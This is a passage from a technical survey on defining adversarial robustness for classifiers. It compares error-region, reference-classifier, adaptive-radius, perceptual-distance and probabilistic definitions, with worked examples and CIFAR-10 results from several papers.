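Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact definition but prove that it makes learning hard for a different reason. Suppose the first two bits are equal in every input that ever occurs, and the true rule copies either the first bit or the second. Both rules fit any sample perfectly, so a learner can't tell from any amount of data which is true. After the attacker flips one of the two bits, the rules give different labels, and a classifier can match only one of them. Averaged over the two rules, its error under attack is at least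 50%, although its clean error can be zero.

They extend this argument to show that no nontrivial class of rules can be learned robustly under every distribution from a polynomial number of examples, even if the attacker can flip only one bit. A class is trivial if it contains only one rule, or two rules that disagree on every input.

Assumptions about the distribution help only to a limited extent. If n-bit inputs are uniformly random, a learner can find rules of the form "all listed bits are 1" as long as the attacker flips at most on the order of log n bits. If the attacker can flip more, the number of examples needed grows faster than any polynomial in n. For example, suppose the inputs are 100-bit strings and the rule lists 40 of the bits. A random string satisfies the rule less than once in a trillion times, so a million examples will almost certainly all be labeled "no" and won't reveal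 which 40 bits are listed. Yet for more than half of all strings, an attacker can satisfy the rule by flipping 20 bits or fewer.

The difficulty disappears if the learner can query the label of any string. It starts with a string of all ones, which the rule accepts, and sets one bit at a time to zero. After 100 queries it has identified the entire list and has no exact-in-the-ball error at any radius.

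Robust learning can also take too much computation. Gourdeau and colleagues start with a problem that is hard to learn, repeat every bit many times and append the correct label as the last bit. A learner that needs only clean accuracy can read that bit, but an attacker can flip it, so a robust learner has to solve the original problem. The repetitions keep the true label constant within the ball, so the result holds under both definitions.

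*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a later thesis that uses the exact definition, remarks that researchers have studied it much less than the constant one.

### When labels are noisy

The proof that the true classifier has no errors assumes one true label at every point. Suppose instead that each point's label is drawn independently at random, and that even the best guess matches it only 70% of the time. The Bayes classifier is then right at all ten of ten given points with probability 0.7^10, or 2.8%, and a ball contains far more than ten points. Taken literally, the error-region definition would therefore give every classifier a score close to zero.

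One remedy is to treat the Bayes classifier's answer, the most likely label at each point, as the true label. The Bayes classifier then has no adversarial errors at any radius, and its clean accuracy is still the highest possible, even if that is only 70%.

This choice also determines whether the trade-off described by Tsipras and colleagues exists. Their attacker reverses the weak features on which the Bayes classifier mainly relies, so the classifier gives almost every attacked input the opposite label. If the label depends on the pixels and the classifier's answer is correct, the attack has changed the class and there is no trade-off. The trade-off remains if the label depends on the object photographed, because an attacked input then keeps the class it was drawn from, just as a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after someone alters its pixels.

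### Counting only perturbations that keep the reference label

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, use a reference classifier g to decide which perturbations count. For image tasks, they have human vision in mind. A point x′ within ε of x is an adversarial error for f only if

- f(x) = g(x)
- g(x′) = g(x)
- f(x′) ≠ g(x)

If the reference labels x and x′ differently, the perturbation doesn't count. If f's label for x already differs from the reference label, the mistake is an ordinary clean error. Diochnos and colleagues call this definition a hybrid because f's answer at x′ must differ from the labels of both the original and the perturbed input.

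Suggala and colleagues then look for the classifier that minimises

clean error + λ · adversarial error

for some weight λ ≥ 0. If g is the Bayes classifier, choosing f = g makes the adversarial error zero and the clean error as low as possible. Any other minimiser must have the same clean error, so it is a Bayes classifier too. Suggala and colleagues prove that the trade-off also vanishes for the logistic loss, a smooth loss used in training, provided that the class probabilities stay at least some fixed distance away from 50%.

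They also find that, under the usual definition, the trade-off vanishes when a Bayes classifier doesn't change its answer within ε of any input, apart from a set of inputs with probability zero. If no Bayes classifier meets this margin condition, minimising the combined error with a large enough λ always sacrifices some clean accuracy.

They illustrate the condition with inputs spread evenly over two squares, running from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3 along the horizontal axis. Each point has its square's label 70% of the time. The Bayes boundary at 0 is a distance of 1 from each square, and linear classifiers trained on 100,000 points kept the lowest possible clean error of 30% up to a radius of 1. At larger radii, the error could rise if λ was large. Noisy labels therefore do not create a trade-off as long as the most likely label stays constant within each ball.

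Suggala and colleagues left open whether CIFAR-10 meets the margin condition at the usual radii. Bartoldson and colleagues' raters assigned some images perturbed at 8/255 to a different class, which suggests that the condition fails for some images if human judgment determines the true label.

Ordinary training can be insufficient even when there is no trade-off. Suggala and colleagues prove that a classifier can have nearly optimal clean accuracy and still fail under almost every attack. For example, suppose the useful features alone allow 99.87% clean accuracy, with class means three standard deviations from the boundary, and 10,000 other features contain only noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that a classifier's weights on the useful features have an l2 norm of 3, and that it gives each noise feature a weight of 0.01. Its clean accuracy is still 99.78%, but an attacker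 who shifts every noise feature by 0.18 makes it wrong more than 99% of the time. The Bayes classifier ignores the noise features, so every one of these errors counts under the new definition.

Kim and Wang take a related approach in *Robust sensible adversarial learning of deep neural networks*, defining a "sensible" adversary under which the Bayes classifier is the most robust classifier, even with more than two classes. Their training algorithm uses what they call implicit loss truncation. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they report robustness against several attacks and high clean accuracy, and say that training did not collapse even for small networks.

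### Comparing probabilities instead of labels

Noise can also stay in the definition if the score compares probabilities. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, propose this for the loss used in adversarial training. Write p(x) for the true probabilities of the labels at x, and f(x) for the network's probabilities. The KL divergence KL(p‖f) measures how much f differs from p and is zero only if they are equal. The two errors are:

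usual robust error = average over x of [ maximum over x′ in B(x, ε) of KL(p(x) ‖ f(x′)) ]

self-consistent robust error = average over x of [ maximum over x′ in B(x, ε) of KL(p(x′) ‖ f(x′)) ]

Suppose a picture has a 90% chance of being labelled "cat", and a perturbed version has a 60% chance. A network that outputs exactly these probabilities predicts "cat" both times, so it passes the usual test of adversarial accuracy. Its usual robust error on the perturbed picture is still 0.23, because that error compares the network's 60% with the original picture's 90%. The self-consistent error compares it with the perturbed picture's own 60%, so it is zero. A network whose output f equals the true probabilities p has zero self-consistent error at any radius, so the most accurate model is also the most robust by this measure.

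Nobody knows p for real images. Pang and colleagues get around this by replacing the KL divergence with a distance D that obeys the triangle inequality:

D(p(x′), f(x′)) ≤ D(p(x′), p(x)) + D(p(x), f(x′))

Write M for the usual error and S for the self-consistent error, both measured with D, and C for the average over x of the largest distance between p(x) and p(x′) in the ball. Taking the maximum over each ball and averaging gives the upper bound below, and rearranging the triangle inequality gives the lower one:

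|M − C| ≤ S ≤ M + C

C depends only on the data, so lowering M lowers the upper bound on S even when p is unknown. But once M falls below C, lowering it further raises the lower bound. In a one-dimensional example with C at about 0.12, S fell for roughly the first 100 training steps and then began to rise as M dropped below C. Pang and colleagues suggest this may help explain why robust accuracy on test data often declines late in adversarial training, though they do not call the explanation conclusive.

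The bounds have limited practical use. C is unknown for photographs, so we can't use them to decide when to stop training. The upper bound also never drops below C, however good the network is.

In experiments, networks trained with plain distances did poorly. Pang and colleagues therefore used the squared error between the two probability vectors, for which they prove a similar bound. Training still uses the clean image's label for the whole ball, and the main change to existing methods is the loss function. They measured these robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at 8/255:

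| Network and training | Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial training | KL | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial training | squared | 82.13% | 49.41% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | KL | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | squared | 83.50% | 49.44% |
| WideResNet-28-10, a million generated images | KL | 85.97% | 60.73% |
| WideResNet-28-10, a million generated images | squared | 88.61% | 61.04% |

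The larger network gained 2.6 points of clean accuracy, mostly from a smaller TRADES weight. The squared loss gave 86.64% at a weight of 6, and lowering the weight to 3 added the other two points. These results were among the best on RobustBench in 2022, but Bartoldson and colleagues far surpassed them two years later with much more data and computation.

Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely label stays the same throughout the ball, so comparing answers with the label at x′ gives the same score as comparing them with the label at x. Their definition therefore leaves the test unchanged but corrects the probabilities that a network should output when its answer shouldn't change. At radii where the true label does change, their test has the same fault as ordinary robust accuracy. They also acknowledge that a trade-off can persist when training data are limited.

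### Who labels the perturbed inputs

A test under the error-region definition needs true labels at points that depend on the model. An attack with 100 steps on each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images produces a million images, far too many for people to label. Raters can check only the final image from each attack, as Bartoldson's team did for the successful ones. But an attack that tries to change the model's prediction from the original label isn't designed to find invariance adversarial examples.

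The lack of labels still keeps researchers away from this definition. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, extends all three definitions to quantum classifiers, which label a quantum state by measuring it. Liu then sets the error-region definition aside because the true class is usually unavailable outside the training set, and works with the other two. Write A for clean accuracy and S for the share of predictions that a given perturbation leaves unchanged. Liu links them by a formula equivalent to

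corrupted-instance accuracy = A · S + (1 − A) · (1 − S)

With two classes, a perturbed prediction is correct if it was correct before and stayed the same, or was wrong before and changed. But multiplying the shares is valid only if whether a prediction changes is independent of whether it was correct. Liu's condition, that all classes and all predictions are equally common, doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a perturbation corrects the 10% of inputs that a classifier got wrong and changes nothing else. The original accuracy A and the share S of unchanged predictions are then both 90%, so the formula gives 82%, but the accuracy on the perturbed inputs is 100%.

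Liu also describes a case in which corrupted-instance accuracy falls to 1 − A because the quantum states of the two classes are so close that a small perturbation can swap them. Liu points out that every such perturbation changes the true class, and that the conflict depends on the distances between the classes, not on the model. Under the error-region definition, a perfect classifier would lose no accuracy in this case.

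Suggala and colleagues suggest using a large network trained on related data as the reference in place of the missing oracle. They acknowledge that the trade-off then returns, because one term of their objective favours the Bayes classifier and the other favours the reference. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the true label changes at 0, the reference switches at 0.3 and the radius is 0.2. For inputs between −0.2 and 0, the attacker can move just past 0, where the true classifier correctly switches its answer but the reference does not. The objective therefore counts adversarial errors against the true classifier on 10% of inputs. The reference has no adversarial errors because it is judged against itself, and its clean error is 15%. When λ, the weight on adversarial error, exceeds 1.5, the reference scores better on the objective than the true classifier.

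Using a reference classifier in place of the true label can also hide real mistakes. If an attack fools both the model and the reference, the reference's label changes and the perturbation no longer counts. Kim and colleagues object that the meaning of robustness then depends on which reference is chosen, and they propose the Voronoi measure to avoid needing one. If a leaderboard judged errors by a reference classifier, that classifier would always have zero adversarial error, and a model closer to human judgement could rank below it.

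## Can the radius, the distance or the worst case be relaxed instead?

Robust accuracy uses one radius for every input, measures it in pixel values, and counts an input as an error if any point in its ball gets the wrong label. Researchers have tried relaxing each of these requirements, mostly in ways that avoid the need for true labels at perturbed points.

### Regions that stop halfway to the other class

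In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri drop the radius altogether. They argue that a radius small enough for inputs close to another class wastes robustness at inputs far from one. In their measure, the attacker may move an input x to any point that is closer to x than to every input of the other class that could ever occur:

V(x) = all points x′ with d(x, x′) < d(z, x′) for every possible input z of the other class

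These regions resemble the Voronoi cells of the earlier section, but only inputs from the other class set their boundaries, and those inputs come from the whole distribution instead of a finite dataset. Where labels are noisy, an input's class is its more likely label.

Suppose inputs lie on a line, with class A between 0 and 1 and again between 6 and 7, and class B between 1.2 and 2. An attacker can move the input at 1 only 0.1 to the right, because class A's region ends at 1.1, halfway to class B. The input at 6 can move 2 to the left. A single radius for all inputs can't exceed 0.1 without making balls of different classes overlap, but 0.1 is only a twentieth of the distance available at 6.

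The matching classifier gives every point the Bayes classifier's label for the closest possible input. Within V(x), that input always has the same class as x, so the label never changes. The classifier's accuracy over these regions therefore equals the Bayes classifier's clean accuracy, and the trade-off disappears for every distribution. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also prove that no classifier can keep this accuracy on regions that are larger around every input.

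However, the regions can be tiny. In the average-brightness problem, where the label of a picture of random pixels depends on whether its average exceeds 0.5, a typical picture is only about 1/255 from the boundary, and the attacker may move it half that far towards the boundary. The Bayes classifier scores 100%, but the score doesn't measure how small the permitted perturbations were.

Learning a classifier that is right throughout such regions takes more than high clean accuracy. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri consider inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, where an input at x is positive with probability x. Suppose a classifier takes a majority vote among the five nearest of 10,000 training points. Near 0.9, the vote is wrong less than 1% of the time, which hardly affects clean accuracy. But the stretch from 0.85 to 0.95 contains about 200 separate groups of five, so one or two of them will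 probably have a wrong majority. Even one makes the input at 0.9 count as an error, because the region around 0.9 contains the whole stretch. This is true even if we shrink the region so that each point in it must be twice as close to 0.9 as to the other class.

Nearest-neighbour voting provably approaches the ideal on regions shrunk by any fixed factor, but the number of neighbours must grow faster than the logarithm of the number of training points and more slowly than the number of points. In a test on synthetic circles with 20% of labels flipped, a classifier that weighted training points by an exponentially decaying function of distance approached the maximum accuracy of 80%. One with a slower, polynomial decay reached good clean accuracy but failed on the regions.

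Each result came from three trials of only 20 test points. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri could run the test because they had designed the distribution. For real data, they call the regions "not computable in practice", since nobody knows every input that could occur.

### A radius for each data point

Chowdhury and Urner independently propose the same ideal classifier in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021), but keep the ball shape. They published the work as *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022).

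Chowdhury and Urner first ask when a single radius is harmless. Their answer uses the margin rate, the share of inputs within a radius r of the most accurate classifier's boundary. If this share is 1%, that classifier's robust error exceeds its clean error by at most one percentage point. The most robust classifier has no higher robust error than that, and its clean error cannot exceed its robust error, so it loses at most one point of clean accuracy. But Chowdhury and Urner also construct a distribution in which a slightly larger radius makes the two classifiers disagree on half of all inputs.

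The adaptive robust loss lets the radius vary between inputs. A classifier makes an error at an input x if it mislabels x, or if its prediction changes anywhere in the largest ball around x on which the ideal classifier's prediction is constant. The ideal classifier can't make the second kind of error, so its adaptive robust error equals its clean error and there is no trade-off.

Because the ideal classifier is unknown, they estimate the radius from the data:

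radius at x = c · (distance from x to the nearest data point of another class)

If c is at most ½, balls around points of different classes cannot overlap, because when two such points are a distance D apart, neither radius exceeds D/2. This rule uses only the data, whereas the training methods described earlier that give each image its own radius derive it from the network's mistakes.

Chowdhury and Urner use four points to illustrate the problem with a fixed radius. Class 0 contains (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9), and class 1 contains (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2). A horizontal boundary at height 1 withstands every l2 perturbation smaller than 0.1, and no boundary can do better for the pair on the left. But it is also only 0.1 from (1, 0.9), whose nearest point of the other class is 1.1 away. With c = ½, the radius at (1, 0.9) is half that distance, 0.55, so the horizontal boundary fails at that point and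 scores 75%. A boundary at height 1 on the left and 1.45 on the right scores 100%.

The estimated radius has the same weakness as the Voronoi cells. In the earlier example with data points at −1 and 3 and a true boundary at 0, each point has a radius of 2 when c is ½, and the true classifier again scores only 50%. On CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity norm, the rule would give every training image a radius of at least 27/255, but Bartoldson and colleagues' raters found that some pictures no longer showed the original class at only 8/255. Lowering c to about 0.15 would give the closest pair of images a radius of 8/255, but images farther from other classes would still get larger radii.

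Chowdhury and Urner prove that, if every input has one true label, a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier can still learn accurately with this expansion. They replace each training point with points drawn at random from its ball, with c = ½, and show that clean error approaches zero as the training set grows. The theorem concerns only clean accuracy, and this classifier's clean error would also approach zero without the expansion. The number of examples in their bound grows like (3√d/r)^d, where d is the number of dimensions and r reflects the margin. For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, that number has over 1,400 digits even with the widest possible margin.

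The experiments use a neural network to classify points from five artificial two-dimensional shapes and six small tables of real measurements. On a shape made of sine curves, adding randomly perturbed points with individual radii raised clean accuracy from 89.6% to 96.2%, compared with 92.9% for the best fixed radius. The share of inputs that passed the adaptive test rose from 71% to 86%. On all six real datasets, individual radii gave the highest clean accuracy or tied for it.

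These datasets are small, though. On an immunotherapy dataset, the reported error rates correspond to five mistakes in 27 cases without the expansion and two with it. The networks were trained with c = ⅔, which is outside the range the theorem covers. The adaptive test on the artificial shapes tried only ten random points per ball, so an attack would probably have found more errors.

### Half the class separation as a common radius

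A more cautious rule keeps one radius but derives it from the closest pair of data points with different labels. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, set it to half the class separation, the largest radius at which no two balls of different classes overlap. They replace the attacker with random noise spread evenly over the ball, because they are concerned with accidental failures of machinery. Their score, minimal separation corruption robustness (MSCR), is the relative change in accuracy:

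MSCR = (accuracy under noise − clean accuracy) / clean accuracy

For CIFAR-10 the radius is 0.106, or 27/255. An ordinary network fell from 91.68% clean accuracy to 59.26% under this noise, so its MSCR is −35.4%. Siedel and colleagues interpret this loss as avoidable, since some classifier could label all the balls correctly. They then trained networks with different amounts of noise and averaged the results over 20 runs:

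| Largest training noise | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise | MSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.68% | 59.26% | −35.4% |
| 0.05 | 90.43% | 83.78% | −7.3% |
| 0.07 | 88.65% | 88.26% | −0.4% |
| 0.106 | 86.05% | 88.19% | +2.5% |
| 0.15 | 81.99% | 84.18% | +2.7% |

The network in the last row has the highest MSCR and the lowest clean accuracy. A positive MSCR means that noise corrects more mistakes than it causes, which can happen because misclassified inputs tend to lie close to the boundary. A classifier that always predicts "cat" has an MSCR of 0, far better than the ordinary network's, so the score is useful only alongside clean accuracy.

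The distances between these images don't force the drop in clean accuracy down the table. A little noise may even improve it. Training with noise up to 0.01 gave 91.93% clean accuracy, but the gain over ordinary training wasn't statistically significant. On a two-dimensional dataset, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) improved significantly, from 99.53% to 99.78%. Its best training noise was 0.007, almost twice the 0.004 radius the rule gives for that dataset.

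The radius has a clear meaning for the dataset, but Siedel and colleagues saw no sudden change in accuracy when the noise reached it. The radius also depends entirely on one pair of points, so on the complete SVHN training set, the duplicate picture with two labels makes it zero.

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) use the same distance to divide the input space into cells that they assume are small enough to contain only one true class. They estimate the chance of a wrong answer in each cell and weight it by how often inputs fall there. This lets them estimate failures in use, including in cells that contain no test data. They needed 250 × 250 cells for a two-dimensional example, and dividing the space of CIFAR-10 images into cells with a side of 0.1 would produce 10^3072 cells. The true label is also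 unknown in cells without data, so they take a vote among the classifier's own answers. As a result, the method counts no failure in such a cell if the classifier is wrong throughout it.

### Reporting the score at every radius

Researchers can report robust accuracy at every radius instead of choosing a better one. Göpfert (2019) proposed this in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* to separate the analysis of robustness from the choice of radius.

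Ranking classifiers by their robustness at one radius can easily mislead, because the order may reverse at another. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, the network trained at 8/255 was more robust at that radius than the one whose training radius rose gradually to 24/255, but at 16/255 the order reversed. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) proves that, for any two sets of radii with none in common, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust throughout the first set and the other throughout the second.

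Curves also depend on the norm. For a linear classifier with weights 3 and 4 on two features, an input whose score is 10 above the threshold is 10/5 = 2 from the boundary under the l2 norm and 10/7 ≈ 1.43 under the l-infinity norm. The ratio between the two distances is the same for every input, so changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve. Göpfert points out that linear classifiers therefore can't illustrate all the ways robustness can vary. With a curved boundary, the norm can affect some inputs much more than others.

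For attacks with a fixed radius, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) finds each image's minimum distance by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Ten halvings narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original width. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) instead uses minimum-norm attacks, which search directly for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. It argues that the complete curve should be the main tool for evaluating robustness.

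A curve of adversarial accuracy against radius shows the trade-off but doesn't remove it. In the two-point example, the curve for the halfway boundary drops below the curve for a constant answer at a radius of 0.5. Readers can see where the curves cross and ignore radii at which perturbations change the true class.

Summarising the curve in one number brings the problem back. The average minimum distance, with clean errors counted as zero, equals the area under the curve. Under the l-infinity norm, a classifier that always answers "cat" keeps 10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 up to a radius of 1, so its area is 0.1. Ding and colleagues' network trained at 8/255 has an area of only about 0.03 up to 24/255. Its robust accuracy is below 2% beyond that radius, so the rest of the curve can add little. By this average, the constant classifier is more robust than the trained network. The median distance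 avoids this mistake, since it is zero for the constant classifier and a little under 8/255 for the trained network.

### Distances that imitate perception

Small balls under pixel norms exclude many harmless changes. Moving a black-and-white digit sideways by one pixel can be an l-infinity perturbation of 1, the largest possible, although everyone still reads the same digit. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses perceptual distance to defend against kinds of change not specified in advance. It cites a 2018 study which found that balls under the usual norms poorly approximate what people perceive as a small change.

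The distance it discusses is LPIPS, the comparison of inner-layer activations that Addepalli and colleagues later used in training. Until then, researchers had mostly used LPIPS to develop and evaluate image generators. The perceptual counterpart of an epsilon-ball is the set of all pictures x′ with

LPIPS(x, x′) ≤ ε

A simple example shows why changing the distance can help. We can compare two 100-pixel pictures by dividing each into four blocks of 25 pixels and measuring the straight-line distance between the four average brightnesses of one and those of the other. Random noise that raises or lowers every pixel by 0.1 has an l2 length of 1, but it shifts each average by only about 0.02, for a distance of about 0.04. Brightening one block by 0.2 also has an l2 length of 1, but its distance is 0.2. A radius of 0.1 in the new distance therefore allows the noise and excludes the bright block,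 which no l2 radius can do because both changes have the same l2 length.

In the same example, however, raising 12 pixels in a block by 0.5 and lowering 12 others by the same amount leaves the average unchanged, so the distance is zero even though the change could draw a new shape. LPIPS uses far richer features than block averages, but an attacker can search for changes that those features miss. Addepalli and colleagues found LPIPS unreliable when it used an ordinarily trained AlexNet.

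A perceptual distance that predicts which changes people notice can still be wrong about which changes alter the label. People may easily notice that someone has turned a red car blue and still call it a car, but they may barely notice the few strokes that turn a 3 into a 5. Human tests of a perceptual distance therefore have to check whether people would label the changed image differently, not just whether they notice the change.

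Replacing the distance with a perceptual one such as LPIPS leaves the rest of the definition unchanged, so the conflict with clean accuracy can return once data points of different classes lie within ε of each other under the new distance. A perceptual distance can only help by moving classes farther apart relative to harmless changes, so that ε can cover more of those changes before the conflict begins. Whether it does so depends on the class separation under that distance, which the l-infinity separations reported above don't help to determine. A distance that always kept harmless changes within ε and other classes outside it would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier.

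### Tolerating a small share of errors

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that the worst-case rule gives rare points too much influence. They allow a tolerance τ and count an input as correct if a random perturbation δ from its ball rarely changes the answer to a wrong one:

probabilistic accuracy = share of test pairs (x, y) for which f(x + δ) = y with probability at least 1 − τ

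In high dimensions, requiring that the answer rarely change within the ball is a weak condition. Suppose an input has 1,000 dimensions and a flat decision boundary lies one tenth of the radius away. Most points in an l2 ball are close to its surface, but their displacement in any given direction is typically only about 3% of the radius. The boundary is therefore more than three standard deviations away, and only about 0.08% of the ball lies beyond it. The input passes a test that tolerates changes in 1% of the ball, yet an attacker can change the answer with barely more than a tenth of the permitted perturbation.

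In 1,000 dimensions, a flat boundary cuts off 1% of the ball when its distance from the center is about 7.3% of the radius. For a linear classifier, tolerating errors on 1% of perturbations at radius ε is therefore the same as tolerating none at radius 0.073ε. In 3,072 dimensions, the factor is about 0.042.

This explains the main theoretical claim of Robey and colleagues. For two Gaussian classes, they find that the linear classifier with the highest probabilistic accuracy is the Bayes classifier for classes whose means have moved toward each other by this much smaller distance. For any fixed tolerance above zero, the gap between its probabilistic error and the clean error of the Bayes classifier for the original classes shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows, but with zero tolerance the gap doesn't vanish.

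In the earlier Gaussian example with unequal classes, the most robust classifier at a radius of 1.9 had a clean accuracy of only 70%. If we add 999 dimensions of pure noise and allow errors on 1% of perturbations, the effective radius falls to 0.14, the best threshold falls from 4.24 to 0.23, and clean accuracy is 97.95%. But this classifier's robust accuracy against an attacker with a radius of 1.9 would be only about 57%. With the 1% tolerance, the best linear classifier collapses to a constant answer at a radius of about 27 instead of 2.

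*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the claim that probabilistically robust classifiers match the clean accuracy of the Bayes classifier in high dimensions. The 2022 proof covers only linear classifiers and these Gaussian classes, with a similar result for linear regression. But the effect also appears in the average-brightness problem, where the Bayes classifier has almost no robust accuracy at 8/255. Random changes to 3,072 values largely cancel out, so the classifier's probabilistic accuracy with a 1% tolerance is about 88% if we ignore the limits on pixel values.

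Robey and colleagues also claim that tolerance can reduce the number of examples needed for learning. They construct a set of classifiers that takes a number of examples proportional to log₂(1/τ₀) to learn with zero tolerance, but only a constant number with a tolerance between τ₀ and 1 − τ₀. This construction doesn't show that image classifiers behave the same way.

Training can minimize the average loss over the worst share τ of perturbations in the ball, known in finance as conditional value at risk, instead of the single worst loss. With ten random perturbations and a tolerance of 20%, for example, the program averages the two highest losses and adjusts the weights to reduce them. This takes much less computation than standard adversarial training because it doesn't need a gradient search for the worst point.

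For CIFAR-10, they drew the random perturbations evenly from the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 and compared the results with a PGD attack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Probabilistic accuracy, 1% tolerance | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Standard adversarial | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Probabilistic training lowers clean accuracy by only about half a point and gives the best result on random perturbations, but the network is as vulnerable to attack as the ordinary one. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, probabilistic training did better, with 26.03% robust accuracy and 99.32% clean accuracy. Standard adversarial training reached 94.45% robust accuracy and 99.16% clean accuracy.

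The measure therefore suits accidental noise better than deliberate attacks. Lowering the tolerance in training made Robey and colleagues' networks more resistant to attack but reduced their clean accuracy.
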